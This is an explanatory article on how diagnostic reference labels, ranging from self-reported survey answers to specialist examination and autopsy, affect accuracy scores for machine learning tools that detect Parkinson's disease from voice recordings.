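# Self-reported and expert diagnoses as reference labels in medical machine learning, with Parkinson's detection from voice as the main case

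## What a reference label is, and what a voice test for Parkinson's is scored against

In medical machine learning, a reference label records whether a person has a disease, and researchers score a diagnostic tool by comparing its output with that label. They can get the label by asking the participant, reading the medical file, having a specialist examine the person, running a laboratory test or, after death, examining the brain. Each of these methods is wrong for some people, so a study's reported accuracy depends on its labels as well as its tool. Research on detecting Parkinson's disease from the voice is a clear example, because its labels range from a ticked box in a phone survey to a neurologist's examination.

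mPower, an iPhone study of Parkinson's that opened in 2015, recorded participants saying "Aaaaah" into the microphone at a steady volume for up to ten seconds. Nothing in the sound file identifies the speaker as a patient, so the label comes from a question in the enrolment survey, which *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016) reproduces: "Have you been diagnosed by a medical professional with Parkinson disease?" Recordings from people who answered "true" count as "Parkinson's". People who answered "false" became the controls, the participants whom a study labels as not having the disease. Another 137 people skipped the question and so have no label.

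### Reference standard, label and "ground truth"

That survey question is the dataset's reference standard, meaning the method a study uses to decide who has the disease. The label is the result for one participant. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines "reference standard" more strictly, as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. It reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. Many datasets use a cheaper method than the best available one, so the looser definition is more practical.

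Machine learning researchers usually call their labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where direct measurements on the ground were used to check what had been inferred from a distance. Medicine rarely has such a direct check. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to write "reference standard" instead, because "ground truth" implies that the absolute truth is known when the label may be uncertain.

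Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a product of human choices. For example, a widely used dataset divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous, but its source classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and nobody can now tell which ones they were. Medical labels can hide uncertainty in a similar way. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes pathologists who disagree about how to classify some bone marrow cells under a microscope. If the dataset keeps only the majority vote, a borderline cell gets a definite label. A model with 94 percent accuracy has then matched the votes 94 percent of the time, but it may not have matched the patients' actual condition that often.

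A dataset's label records what somebody wrote down about whether a person has Parkinson's. If the person's actual condition is different, the dataset contains a label error.

### How researchers score a tool

Suppose a study has 100 participants labelled as having Parkinson's and 100 controls, and a voice tool flags or clears each one. The counts below are invented.

| | Labelled Parkinson's | Labelled control | Total |
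|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Tool clears | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 90 percent. A patient who has just received a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. For a flag, that likelihood is the positive predictive value, here 80 of 90, or 89 percent. For an all-clear, it is the negative predictive value, here 90 of 110, or 82 percent.

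Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. If the same tool screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom had Parkinson's, it would flag 80 of those 100 along with 990 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 7 percent. Sensitivity and specificity are steadier, but Bossuyt and colleagues stress that they also vary with the setting, the way patients present and the definition of the reference standard.

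Most voice models produce a score, and the researcher chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the cut-off flags more patients but also more controls. To avoid depending on one cut-off, studies often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. For example, 100 patients and 100 controls form 10,000 patient-control pairs, and if the patient has the higher score in 8,500 of them, the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

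All these figures use the label in place of the disease. In most diagnostic studies nobody can determine the disease with certainty, so, as *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out, the study can only establish how well the test and the reference standard agree. The result is apparent accuracy, which means accuracy against the study's labels. Suppose one of the ten flagged controls in the table has early Parkinson's that no doctor has yet recognised. The table counts that person as a false positive even though the tool was right.

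### Parkinson's disease and the voice

Parkinson's is a movement disorder. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a systematic review, reports that 8.5 million people have it. In people with the disease, nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger, die in a part of the midbrain called the substantia nigra. Movements become slow (bradykinesia), muscles resist when another person moves the limb (rigidity), and many patients have a tremor at rest. Balance can also fail. Pathologists regard Lewy bodies, clumps of misfolded alpha-synuclein protein inside nerve cells, as the mark of the disease in brain tissue.

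No routine test settles a Parkinson's diagnosis. Doctors diagnose the disease from the patient's history and a physical examination, using criteria that the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society published in 2015. The criteria require bradykinesia together with rigidity or rest tremor, and scans, skin biopsies and genetic tests can only support the diagnosis, according to *Diagnosis and Management of Parkinson Disease in Individuals with Pre-Existing Mood Disorders*. Brain imaging is expensive and unsuited to large-scale screening, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *New blood test could help detect early stages of Parkinson's disease*. The blood test that the centre announced in October 2026 is still experimental, with results from 66 people.

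The examination is difficult because other conditions look similar. *CSF alpha-Synuclein Seed Amplification Assay results in routine clinically collected samples* (Dinter, Margraff and colleagues, 2026) describes about 120 patients with slowness and rigidity at a Dresden hospital, of whom only 41 were diagnosed with Parkinson's. Others had progressive supranuclear palsy, multiple system atrophy or dementia with Lewy bodies, and a few had symptoms caused by a drug. All of them had undergone a spinal tap, so the group probably included more puzzling cases than an ordinary clinic would see. Even so, the results show that many patients with these signs do not have Parkinson's, which helps explain why doctors who are not specialists make more mistakes.

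Parkinson's also affects the movements that produce speech, and up to 90 percent of people with the disease eventually develop speech symptoms, according to *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*. The typical pattern is hypokinetic dysarthria, in which every part of the speech apparatus moves too little, so the voice grows quieter and flatter in pitch, and often breathy or rough. *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson's Disease Screening via Joint Transfer Function–Feature–Classifier–Ensemble Selection* explains that stiff, slow muscles in the larynx bring the vocal folds together weakly or unevenly, and that weaker breathing lowers the air pressure beneath them. In a recording, this appears as small variations in pitch (jitter) and loudness (shimmer) from one vibration to the next, and as more noise relative to the tone. Researchers use a held vowel to study the vibration of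 the vocal folds, and running speech to study articulation and intonation.

None of this is specific to Parkinson's. Iyer, Kemp and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A machine learning method to process voice samples* that jitter and shimmer also increase with age from midlife onwards. The diagnosis does not require a speech problem, according to *Dysarthria and idiopathic Parkinson's disease*, although a neurologist may well notice a faint voice during the visit and count it as supporting evidence.

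Researchers disagree about when the voice begins to change. *Intensive Speech Therapy for Hypokinetic Dysarthria in Parkinson's Disease* dates dysarthria to several years after the first signs of the disease in most patients, whereas *Intra-individual Variations in Voice Variables Among Individuals With and Without Parkinson's Disease* lists voice changes among the first symptoms, possibly five years before diagnosis. The disagreement may partly come from counting different things, since a microphone can pick up changes too slight for a listener to call a speech disorder. Diagnosis can also come years after the first signs. If the earlier date is right, a good voice tool would flag people whom no doctor has diagnosed, and a dataset labeled from existing diagnoses would list them as controls.

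### The kinds of label, from cheapest to dearest

A **self-reported diagnosis** is a participant's statement that a professional has diagnosed them with the disease. Collecting it takes one survey question, which is how mPower could gather voice recordings from 5,826 people. It differs from self-diagnosis, in which someone with a shaking hand decides without seeing a doctor that they have Parkinson's. It also differs from reported symptoms, which mPower collected in separate surveys that asked about things like trouble getting dressed or getting around in public. A person can have many such troubles without having a diagnosis.

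The literal wording of the mPower question excludes self-diagnosis, but no clinician checked the answers. The app also asked for the year of diagnosis, the year medication began and the kind of clinician in charge, so an analyst can look for contradictions. An answer of "false" is weaker evidence that someone doesn't have Parkinson's than it seems, because it means only that no professional has diagnosed them, and they may be in the early, unrecognised years of the disease.

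Taking a label from medical records requires someone to obtain the files and read them. *Revisiting the Association Between Calcium Channel Blockers and Parkinson's Disease* describes a thorough version of this process in E3N, a long-running study of women. The researchers found possible cases through self-reported diagnoses, death certificates and claims for Parkinson's drugs, then contacted the women and requested their neurologists' records. An expert panel sorted the cases into definite, probable, possible or no Parkinson's. A definite case had at least two of four motor signs, a clear response to treatment and no early indication of a different disease. The analysis kept the definite and probable cases.

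For women without records, the E3N researchers used an algorithm that predicted the diagnosis from drug claims and medical visits. They had earlier compared its predictions with clinical diagnoses and found a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 88 percent among women who reported Parkinson's or took drugs for it. A label can therefore be a test result, with an error rate measured against another label.

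**Specialist examination.** An expert clinical diagnosis comes from a neurologist, often a movement disorders specialist, who has examined the person. Each label requires an appointment, which limits the size of the dataset. Iyer and colleagues collected telephone recordings from 50 patients whose diagnosis a movement disorders neurologist had confirmed and from 50 controls. No neurologist examined the controls, who only reported whether they had ever had a speech, neurological or psychiatric disorder. A dataset whose patients were diagnosed by specialists can therefore still take half its labels from self-report.

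The leading candidate for a biological test is the alpha-synuclein seed amplification assay. A clinician draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back, and a laboratory mixes it with normal alpha-synuclein. If the sample contains misfolded protein, the normal protein clumps around this seed and a dye lights up. *Seed Amplification Assays for Parkinson's Disease* (Kong, Satoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93 to 95 percent and a pooled specificity of 94 percent for Parkinson's and dementia with Lewy bodies.

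However, the assay detects a protein that other diseases share. In Dresden it was positive in all 41 patients with Parkinson's, but also in 13 of 46 with Alzheimer's disease. Conversely, Mastrangelo, Wurster and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical correlates of a negative cerebrospinal fluid α-synuclein seed amplification assay result*, found a negative result in 62 of 473 patients whom specialists had diagnosed with Parkinson's. They suspect that some were misdiagnosed and that others belong to a distinct group with few or no Lewy bodies. Whether that group has Parkinson's depends partly on how the disease is defined, and researchers have made two proposals to define it biologically for research. For now, studies such as the one in Dresden judge the assay by its agreement with the clinical diagnosis, so it cannot yet serve as an independent check on that diagnosis.

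A definitive diagnosis of Parkinson's still requires a pathologist to examine the brain at autopsy, according to *Neuroimaging and Pathology Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease and Parkinsonism*. This is nearly impossible for a voice study, because researchers would have to record people, wait years and then obtain tissue from those who had agreed to donate it.

A more expensive reference label is not always more accurate. For example, a participant's report of a diagnosis that a specialist has confirmed over ten years may be more reliable than a note in a medical file from one early visit.

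### Labels for training and labels for testing

During training, researchers adjust the model until its output fits the labels. During testing, they compare its output with the labels of people whose recordings were not used in training. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on AI for endometriosis, explains that a model trained on scans labelled by a radiologist learns to replicate that radiologist's opinion.

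A model may still learn the right pattern when some training labels are wrong, if enough of the other examples are good, but a wrong test label alters the score however good or bad the model is. The checklist by Tejani and colleagues accordingly has one item for the source of the labels and another for how researchers annotated the test set.

Voice studies often use the same reference standard for training and testing. Iyer and colleagues randomly divided one pool of recordings into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, and repeated the split 100 times, so both sets had the same reference standard. A study could instead train on thousands of cheap labels and test on a smaller group of people whom a specialist had examined.

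An AUC of 0.85 against survey answers and an AUC of 0.85 against neurologists' examinations measure different things, even when the voice recordings are the same ten seconds of "aaah". Comparing them requires knowing how often each kind of label is wrong and how those errors affect the AUC.

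## How accurate an expert diagnosis of Parkinson's is

In the main autopsy series, pathologists confirmed between 76 and 99 percent of the Parkinson's diagnoses that neurologists had made while the patients were alive. Much of that range comes from differences in how long the patients had been ill, which patients were autopsied and which diseases the researchers counted as Parkinson's. Specialist labels in a voice dataset also contain errors, and estimating the error rate requires knowing how specialists reach the diagnosis.

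### From examination to diagnosis

The first formal rules for diagnosing Parkinson's were the UK Brain Bank criteria of 1988, based on work at a brain bank in London. *Diagnostic Criteria for Parkinson's Disease* (Marsili, Rizzo and Colosimo, 2018) describes them as three steps.

1. The neurologist establishes parkinsonism, the syndrome that Parkinson's shares with several other diseases. The patient must have bradykinesia and at least one of rigidity, a rest tremor of 4 to 6 beats per second, or unsteadiness. Bradykinesia means more than slowness here, because repeated movements must also lose speed as the patient goes on.
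2. The neurologist looks for signs of another cause. These include repeated strokes, antipsychotic drugs at the time symptoms began, paralysis of vertical eye movement, poor coordination from damage to the cerebellum, early dementia and early severe failure of the nerves that control blood pressure and the bladder. A patient who does not improve on levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, also drops out at this step.
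3. The patient must show at least three of eight supporting features. Four concern the course of the illness and its treatment: an excellent response to levodopa, a response that lasts five years or more, severe involuntary movements caused by the drug, and an illness of at least ten years. The others are onset on one side, lasting asymmetry, rest tremor and steady progression.

The International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society (MDS) replaced this scheme in 2015, keeping the same entry requirement except that unsteadiness no longer counts towards it. Any of nine "absolute exclusions" rules Parkinson's out. The neurologist then weighs ten "red flags", such as frequent falls within three years of onset, against four supportive findings: a dramatic response to levodopa, involuntary movements caused by levodopa, rest tremor in a limb, and either a lost sense of smell or a heart scan that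 shows damaged nerves.

A patient with at least two supportive findings and no red flags has "clinically established" Parkinson's. A patient with one or two red flags can still have "clinically probable" Parkinson's if they have at least as many supportive findings as red flags. The society expected at least 90 percent of people in the established category to have the disease, and at least 80 percent of those in the probable category.

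In *Revisiting the 2015 MDS diagnostic criteria for Parkinson disease*, Fox, Luca and colleagues (2025) checked the individual criteria against 28 autopsy studies. Response to levodopa was among the most useful. Doctors had recorded a good response in 84 percent of 917 people with confirmed Parkinson's, compared with 36 percent of 293 with multiple system atrophy and 15 percent of 63 with progressive supranuclear palsy, two diseases often mistaken for Parkinson's. A good response therefore makes Parkinson's more likely but does not prove it. Most of the studies did not report the size of the improvement, although the criteria depend on it.

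Severe trouble with speaking or swallowing in the first five years of the disease, such as speech that listeners mostly cannot understand, is a red flag that counts against Parkinson's. Fox and colleagues found this in 2.5 percent of 116 people with Parkinson's and in 46 percent of 160 with multiple system atrophy. A specialist who follows the criteria therefore uses severe speech problems to help decide the label. This is one way label errors can become correlated with a voice tool's errors.

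Formal criteria can also exclude patients who otherwise look typical. *Diagnostic Validation for Participants in the Washington State Parkinson Disease Registry* (Kim, Leverenz and colleagues, 2018) describes a person with schizophrenia who had a one-sided rest tremor and responded excellently to levodopa. This person did not meet the UK criteria because they were being treated with antipsychotics when the symptoms began. A clinician could not tell from the examination alone whether this person had Parkinson's.

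The MDS criteria came from a literature review and expert consensus, and were meant to reproduce the reasoning of experienced specialists. Postuma, Poewe and colleagues therefore compared them with expert diagnosis in *Validation of the MDS clinical diagnostic criteria for Parkinson's disease*, and found that the "probable" category agreed with the experts in about 93 percent of cases. This figure measures how well the criteria reproduce expert diagnosis, but only an autopsy study can show how often the experts are right.

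### What pathologists found

At autopsy, a pathologist looks for a loss of pigmented nerve cells in the brainstem, including the substantia nigra, and for Lewy bodies in some of the surviving cells. Hughes, Daniel and colleagues (1992), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of idiopathic Parkinson's disease*, examined the brains of 100 patients whom consultant neurologists had diagnosed with Parkinson's, and found Lewy bodies in the substantia nigra of 76. When the researchers applied formal criteria to the old records, accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent. Adler, Beach and colleagues (2014), in *Low clinical diagnostic accuracy of early vs advanced Parkinson disease*, report that 89 of the patients met the criteria and 73 of those had the disease, so the criteria had removed eight wrong diagnoses and three correct ones.

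In 2001 Hughes, Daniel and Lees reported on another 100 consecutive diagnoses, of which 90 proved correct. They suggested that 90 percent might be the best doctors could do with the criteria of the time. A year later, in *The accuracy of diagnosis of parkinsonian syndromes*, Hughes, Daniel and colleagues reviewed 143 people with parkinsonism seen by neurologists linked to a specialist service in London. Pathologists confirmed 72 of the 73 final diagnoses of Parkinson's. The researchers suspected that these specialists recognised patterns that no formal criteria capture.

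The 99 percent figure has two weaknesses as a guide to other datasets. In their final diagnoses, the specialists missed seven of the 79 people found to have Parkinson's at autopsy. The sample was also unusual. The brains came from fewer than 5 percent of the parkinsonian patients who attended the outpatient clinics each year, and nearly half of the donors had a diagnosis other than Parkinson's, compared with about a quarter of the clinic's patients. Those with a Parkinson's diagnosis had been ill for 16 years on average, so their doctors had plenty of time to correct a mistake.

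A 2016 meta-analysis of 11 studies that used autopsy as the reference standard put the accuracy of clinical diagnosis at 80.6 percent. Doctors who were mostly not specialists reached 73.8 percent. Movement disorder specialists reached 79.6 percent at the first assessment and 83.9 percent after follow-up. Wroge, Özkanca and colleagues report in *Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis Using Machine Learning and Voice* that their voice model beats these figures, although they scored it against self-reported diagnoses.

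The estimate for specialists at a first visit is very uncertain, with a 95 percent credible interval from 46 to 95 percent, so it is unclear from the meta-analysis how much better they are than other doctors at that stage. Two methods with similar overall accuracy can also make very different errors. Marsili and colleagues report that the UK criteria had an overall accuracy of 82.7 percent, nearly the same as the specialists, but a specificity of only 34 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the specialists. The criteria picked up most people with Parkinson's but also accepted about two-thirds of those who had something else.

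Newer results from the London brain bank show higher accuracy. Virameteekul (2022), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Parkinson's disease*, compared the records of 141 people who had Parkinson's at autopsy with those of 126 who had other forms of parkinsonism. The treating clinicians' diagnoses were right in 84.3 percent of cases within five years of the first symptoms, and their final diagnoses were right in 90.3 percent. The MDS criteria for probable Parkinson's, applied afterwards to the same records, were right in 89.5 and 92.5 percent of cases at the same two points.

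The MDS criteria did much worse in a group closer to the general population. Brownlee, Counsell and Macleod (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy in an incidence cohort of Parkinson's disease*, followed people with newly diagnosed parkinsonism in north-east Scotland, examining them every year until death. Among the 71 who had an autopsy, the criteria identified only 59 percent of those with Parkinson's, whereas the neurologists' own diagnosis identified 94 percent. When the criteria missed a patient, the reason was often slow vertical eye movements or a loss of sensation originating in the cortex, both of which are exclusions. The patients in the study were 74 on average at diagnosis, older than in most brain-bank studies, and Brownlee and colleagues point out that older patients more often have other illnesses or a second brain disease. A researcher who admits only patients who meet the criteria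 may therefore get cleaner labels but fewer elderly patients and complicated cases.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as Parkinson's. *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis* (di Biase, Pecoraro and Di Lazzaro, 2025) found that pathologists had confirmed 852 of 1,048 diagnoses (81 percent) in UK brain banks. *Pathology and Genetics in a Global Cohort of Parkinsonian Disorders* (Wu, du Toit and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,059 of 1,171 (90 percent) from brain banks in several countries. The second study treated Parkinson's and dementia with Lewy bodies as one disease when examining brain tissue, whereas the first counted dementia with Lewy bodies as a misdiagnosis. Counting the roughly 38 patients who had only dementia with Lewy bodies as correctly diagnosed would raise the first study's figure to about 85 percent.

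### Why early disease is hardest

The longest-running evidence comes from Arizona, where movement disorder specialists examined volunteers every year until death. Adler, Beach and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Diagnostic Accuracy of Early/Advanced Parkinson Disease*, grouped these volunteers by their status at the first study visit. The table compares their results with those from the UK. The London counts are calculated from the percentages Virameteekul reports.

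| Source | Patients diagnosed with Parkinson's | Confirmed at autopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues, 2021 | Untreated, or no clear response to drugs | 15 of 54 (28%) |
| Adler and colleagues, 2021 | Responding to drugs, ill for under 5 years | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Adler and colleagues, 2021 | Responding to drugs, ill for 5 years or more | 114 of 128 (89%) |
| di Biase and colleagues | Diagnosed within 3 years of first symptoms | 46 of 81 (57%) |
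| Virameteekul | Diagnosis within 5 years of first symptoms | about 116 of 133 (87%) |
| Virameteekul | Final diagnosis | about 117 of 119 (98%) |

The 28 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The Arizona specialists had called these cases only "possible" Parkinson's, and in the 2014 report on the same study, such patients were about 80 years old when symptoms began. Even so, the rest of the table shows that a specialist's diagnosis is clearly less reliable in the first few years than after a long illness.

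One reason is that some of the criteria can only be assessed years after onset. In the first year, a neurologist cannot know whether a patient will still respond to levodopa after five years, and has no evidence of a response if the patient has not started the drug. Several red flags describe what happens within three, five or ten years of onset. Signs of another disease may also not have appeared yet. A patient with progressive supranuclear palsy, for example, may at first have only slowness and stiffness, and develop the characteristic difficulty in moving the eyes later.

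Doctors do correct many of these mistakes. Räty, Kuusimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Accuracy of a Diagnosis of Parkinson Disease Over 10 Years*, reviewed the records of 1,626 patients in south-west Finland and found that 13.3 percent had their Parkinson's diagnosis changed, either by their neurologists or by the reviewers. The neurologists' changes came a median of 22 months after the original diagnosis. If a study had recorded those patients' voices in the first year, the recordings would still be labelled "Parkinson's" unless someone had updated the labels.

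Some diagnoses are still wrong after follow-up. *Confirming Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* cites a study by Rajput and colleagues in which 65 percent of diagnoses made at the first visit agreed with the autopsy, compared with 76 percent after years of observation.

### The diseases that pass for Parkinson's

In the study by Wu and colleagues, 112 donors had a Parkinson's diagnosis but no Lewy body disease. Of these, 36 had progressive supranuclear palsy and 29 had multiple system atrophy. Patients with progressive supranuclear palsy tend to fall early and lose control of vertical eye movements. In multiple system atrophy, slowed movement comes with poor control of blood pressure or the bladder, poor coordination, or both. Another 14 donors had Alzheimer's disease, and eight had no brain disease that the pathologists could identify.

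*Refining the diagnostic accuracy of Parkinsonian disorders using metaphenomic annotation* (2025) covers about 9,200 autopsy cases from 125 studies. Doctors had diagnosed Parkinson's in 7.2 percent of people with multiple system atrophy and 8.3 percent of those with progressive supranuclear palsy.

Vascular parkinsonism, which results from strokes or damage to the brain's small blood vessels, was among the most common new diagnoses in Finland, along with the two diseases above. Some medicines, especially antipsychotics, also cause parkinsonism. Essential tremor can also resemble Parkinson's, although the shaking occurs mainly when the person uses their hands rather than at rest.

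A dopamine transporter scan, which shows whether the nerve endings that release dopamine are intact, helps distinguish Parkinson's from some of these conditions. Among the Finnish patients who had a scan, the result was normal in 40 of the 109 whose diagnosis later changed but in only one of the 480 whose diagnosis did not. The scan is much less useful for separating Parkinson's from the diseases that most resemble it, because they damage the same nerve endings. In the autopsy studies that Fox and colleagues gathered, the scan was normal in none of 47 people with Parkinson's, 2.4 percent of those with multiple system atrophy and 6.8 percent of those with progressive supranuclear palsy.

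Doctors also miss Parkinson's in some people, who may then end up in a study's control group. Among 993 people in UK brain banks whose brains showed Parkinson's, di Biase and colleagues found 151 who had never received the diagnosis. Alzheimer's disease was the most common diagnosis they received instead, and about 27 had no diagnosis at all.

### The seed amplification assay as a reference

The alpha-synuclein seed amplification assay detects the misfolded protein found in Lewy bodies without relying on a neurologist's judgement. Kong and colleagues report high sensitivity and specificity for the assay, but these figures are hard to interpret when it is compared with a clinical diagnosis, because errors in the diagnosis limit how well any test can score.

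In the brain banks that Wu and colleagues studied, 90 percent of people with a Parkinson's diagnosis had Lewy body disease. If those diagnoses were treated as correct, a perfect detector of Lewy bodies would have appeared to miss one patient in ten. Misdiagnosis at that rate could explain most of the negative results that Mastrangelo and colleagues found in specialist-diagnosed patients, but these figures are not enough to show that it did.

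Researchers disagree about whether to define Parkinson's by its biology. A biological definition could identify the disease before movement problems appear, and it would not depend on the doctor's experience. But Lewy bodies and the illness do not always occur together. Wu and colleagues found Lewy body disease in 33 of 745 donors who had been neurologically normal in life. *The clinical diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* describes an older study of 273 people without Parkinson's, in which the share with Lewy bodies rose from 3.8 percent among those in their fifties to 12.8 percent among those in their eighties. Some of the people with Lewy bodies may have been in the earliest stage of the disease, and others might never have fallen ill.

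Some carriers of a harmful variant in the gene *LRRK2* have typical Parkinson's symptoms, yet pathologists find no Lewy bodies, which are clumps containing misfolded alpha-synuclein, in their brains. A definition that requires the misfolded protein would exclude these patients, even though a neurologist would diagnose and treat them in the usual way.

Autopsy does not give a certain diagnosis either. Dickson, Braak and colleagues (2009), in *Neuropathological assessment of Parkinson's disease*, call the pathologist's diagnosis "at best, a probability statement", because tissue cannot show with certainty which symptoms a person had. The Arizona researchers therefore counted a case as Parkinson's only if the person had both Lewy bodies with nerve cell loss and a record of parkinsonism in life.

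The assay has not yet changed what a specialist's label usually means. *Layered classification in Parkinson's disease* (2026) notes that the 2015 criteria leave it out because they predate its current role. In December 2025 Fox and colleagues wrote that the assay still needed careful validation and that access was mostly limited to research, so they expected clinical diagnosis to remain the first step.

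### What "expert-confirmed" guarantees in a dataset

When a dataset's documentation describes its patients as expert-confirmed, readers can be fairly sure that a trained doctor found parkinsonism and that the patients differ from healthy people. They can be much less sure that the cause is Parkinson's disease. Di Biase and colleagues put overall diagnostic accuracy in the UK brain banks at 91 percent, but that figure includes 1,242 healthy people, nearly all of whom were easy to classify. Among the patients alone, 19 percent of the diagnoses were wrong by the study's definition.

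"Expert diagnosis" also covers very different procedures. The expert may be a movement disorder specialist who has treated the patient for ten years or a general neurologist who saw the patient once, and may or may not have applied formal criteria. The number of years since onset is especially informative about accuracy. The patients whose telephone recordings Iyer and colleagues analysed had been ill for 9.5 years on average, which puts most of them in the more reliable range of five years or more. At the Arizona rate for that range, about four of the 40 would still have had a disease other than Parkinson's. A voice study that recruits newly diagnosed patients, whom a screening tool most needs to recognise, is likely to have a higher rate of misdiagnosis.

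An expert may not have examined the controls, as in the study by Iyer and colleagues. Their controls were 48 years old on average, and few people of that age have unrecognised Parkinson's, so the missing examinations probably did little harm. They would matter more in a study that matched controls to patients by age, because undiagnosed disease is more common in older people.

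## How often people who report a Parkinson's diagnosis have the disease

Researchers who checked self-reported diagnoses of Parkinson's have confirmed between 31 and 100 percent of them. Among people who had volunteered for Parkinson's research, they confirmed 93 to 97 percent. The lowest figures come from small samples of older people in the general population. Participants in a phone study such as mPower are more like the research volunteers, but no clinician checked their answers, so the comparison is indirect.

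A self-report can be wrong because a doctor misdiagnosed the participant or because the participant misunderstood a correct diagnosis, for example by remembering essential tremor as Parkinson's. A specialist who examines the participant can catch either mistake. Most of the results measure how often a self-report agrees with an expert clinical diagnosis, which autopsies show is sometimes wrong.

### Volunteers in research registries

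The Washington State Parkinson Disease Registry lists patients willing to take part in research. Its staff enrol applicants who say that a clinician of any specialty has diagnosed them with Parkinson's. Kim and colleagues put the 1,278 active members in random order, tried to reach the first 168, and obtained enough information on 106. Parkinson's specialists examined 77 of the 106 for the study and had examined another 21 for earlier research. The other eight gave access to their neurologists' records. A panel of specialists then agreed that 99 of the 106, or 93.4 percent, met the UK Brain Bank criteria.

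Some of the seven who failed probably did have Parkinson's. The criteria excluded the person with schizophrenia because of antipsychotic drugs, and another person because of an abnormal foot reflex, despite an otherwise typical history with a long response to levodopa. If both had Parkinson's, the figure would be 95 percent. The other five are more doubtful. Three had early and severe failure of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and two of them met the criteria for multiple system atrophy. The last two had unusual features, such as early unsteadiness and only a modest response to levodopa.

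Fox Trial Finder, a website of the Michael J. Fox Foundation, matches volunteers to clinical trials. In *Feasibility of Virtual Research Visits in Fox Trial Finder*, Dorsey, Wagner and colleagues (2015) invited about 11,000 members who had reported a Parkinson's diagnosis. About 2 percent agreed, and 166 completed a video call with a neurologist specialising in Parkinson's. The neurologists took a history and watched the person move, but could not test rigidity or balance. They judged Parkinson's the most likely diagnosis in 97 percent of cases. In the rest, they suspected multiple system atrophy in two people, and essential tremor, vascular parkinsonism and dystonia in one each.

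The same foundation runs Fox Insight, an online study in which participants fill in questionnaires at home. It counts people as patients if they report a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, according to *Innovative Recruitment Strategies to Increase Diversity of Participation in Parkinson's Disease Research*. In *Video-based Parkinson's disease assessments in a nationwide cohort of Fox Insight participants*, Myers, Tarolli and colleagues (2021) held video visits with 203 people, including some who had reported no diagnosis. A movement disorder expert judged that 159 had Parkinson's and 44 did not. These judgments agreed with the self-reports with a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

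Kappa does not measure how many of the self-reported patients were right, but Ray's news article about the study, *Participating Virtually Appears Workable for Parkinson's Research*, adds that eight of the 44 had reported a Parkinson's diagnosis. These numbers imply that about 165 of the 203 reported Parkinson's and that the expert agreed with about 157 of them, or 95 percent.

Nebraska's state registry gave a lower figure, but its entries came from diagnosing doctors and from pharmacists who dispensed Parkinson's drugs as well as from patients, so it doesn't test self-report alone. In *Evaluation of Parkinson's disease in entrants on the Nebraska State Parkinson's Disease Registry* (2006), Kim and colleagues had a movement disorder specialist estimate each person's probability of having Parkinson's, and counted anything above 50 percent as confirmed. This confirmed 82 percent of the 172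 people whose medical records the team reviewed and 77.5 percent of the 40 people whom the specialist examined. The most common reasons for rejecting a diagnosis were parkinsonism caused by drugs, multiple system atrophy, vascular disease and essential tremor.

### Farmers and samples of the general population

The Agricultural Health Study follows more than 80,000 people in Iowa and North Carolina, mostly farmers and their spouses. Because it is a general health study, it did not recruit people for their interest in Parkinson's. The enrolment survey asked, "has a doctor ever told you that you had Parkinson's disease?"

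Between 2002 and 2008, movement disorder specialists examined 137 people who had reported having Parkinson's disease. Two specialists independently reviewed the evidence on each person, and they confirmed the diagnosis in 115, or 84 percent (Shrestha, Parks and colleagues, 2021, *Parkinson's disease case ascertainment in a large prospective cohort*).

Between 2012 and 2017, the researchers used a detailed questionnaire instead of an examination. It asked about symptoms, treatment and other diagnoses, and an algorithm compared the answers with published diagnostic criteria. Of 451 people whose Parkinson's had been reported in a survey, the algorithm classed 35 percent as probable cases and 42.6 percent as possible ones, a total of 77.6 percent. Relatives or other proxies answered for about half of the people in this second check, who had died or were too ill to respond.

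The UK's Cognitive Function and Ageing Study (MRC CFAS) recruited a random sample of 13,004 people aged 65 and over. Interviewers with no clinical experience of Parkinson's asked participants whether they had ever been diagnosed with it, and 133 said yes. *The frequency and validity of self-reported diagnosis of Parkinson's Disease* (Foltynie, Matthews and colleagues, 2006) describes autopsies on ten people who had reported the disease. Only four brains showed typical Parkinson's changes. A fifth had too few Lewy bodies for the diagnosis. The other five had progressive supranuclear palsy, Huntington's disease, mineral deposits in the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help control movement), protein deposits in the brain's blood vessels, and possible Alzheimer's disease.

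The lowest result comes from Veranópolis, a town in southern Brazil, where researchers asked 2,713 residents aged 60 or over one question about having Parkinson's. Sixty said yes, and two movement disorder specialists examined 29 of them. Nine had Parkinson's under the criteria of the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society, nine had a different form of parkinsonism, and eleven had some other condition (Pereira, Soares and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical-based diagnosis and self-reported Parkinson's disease in a population-based sample*).

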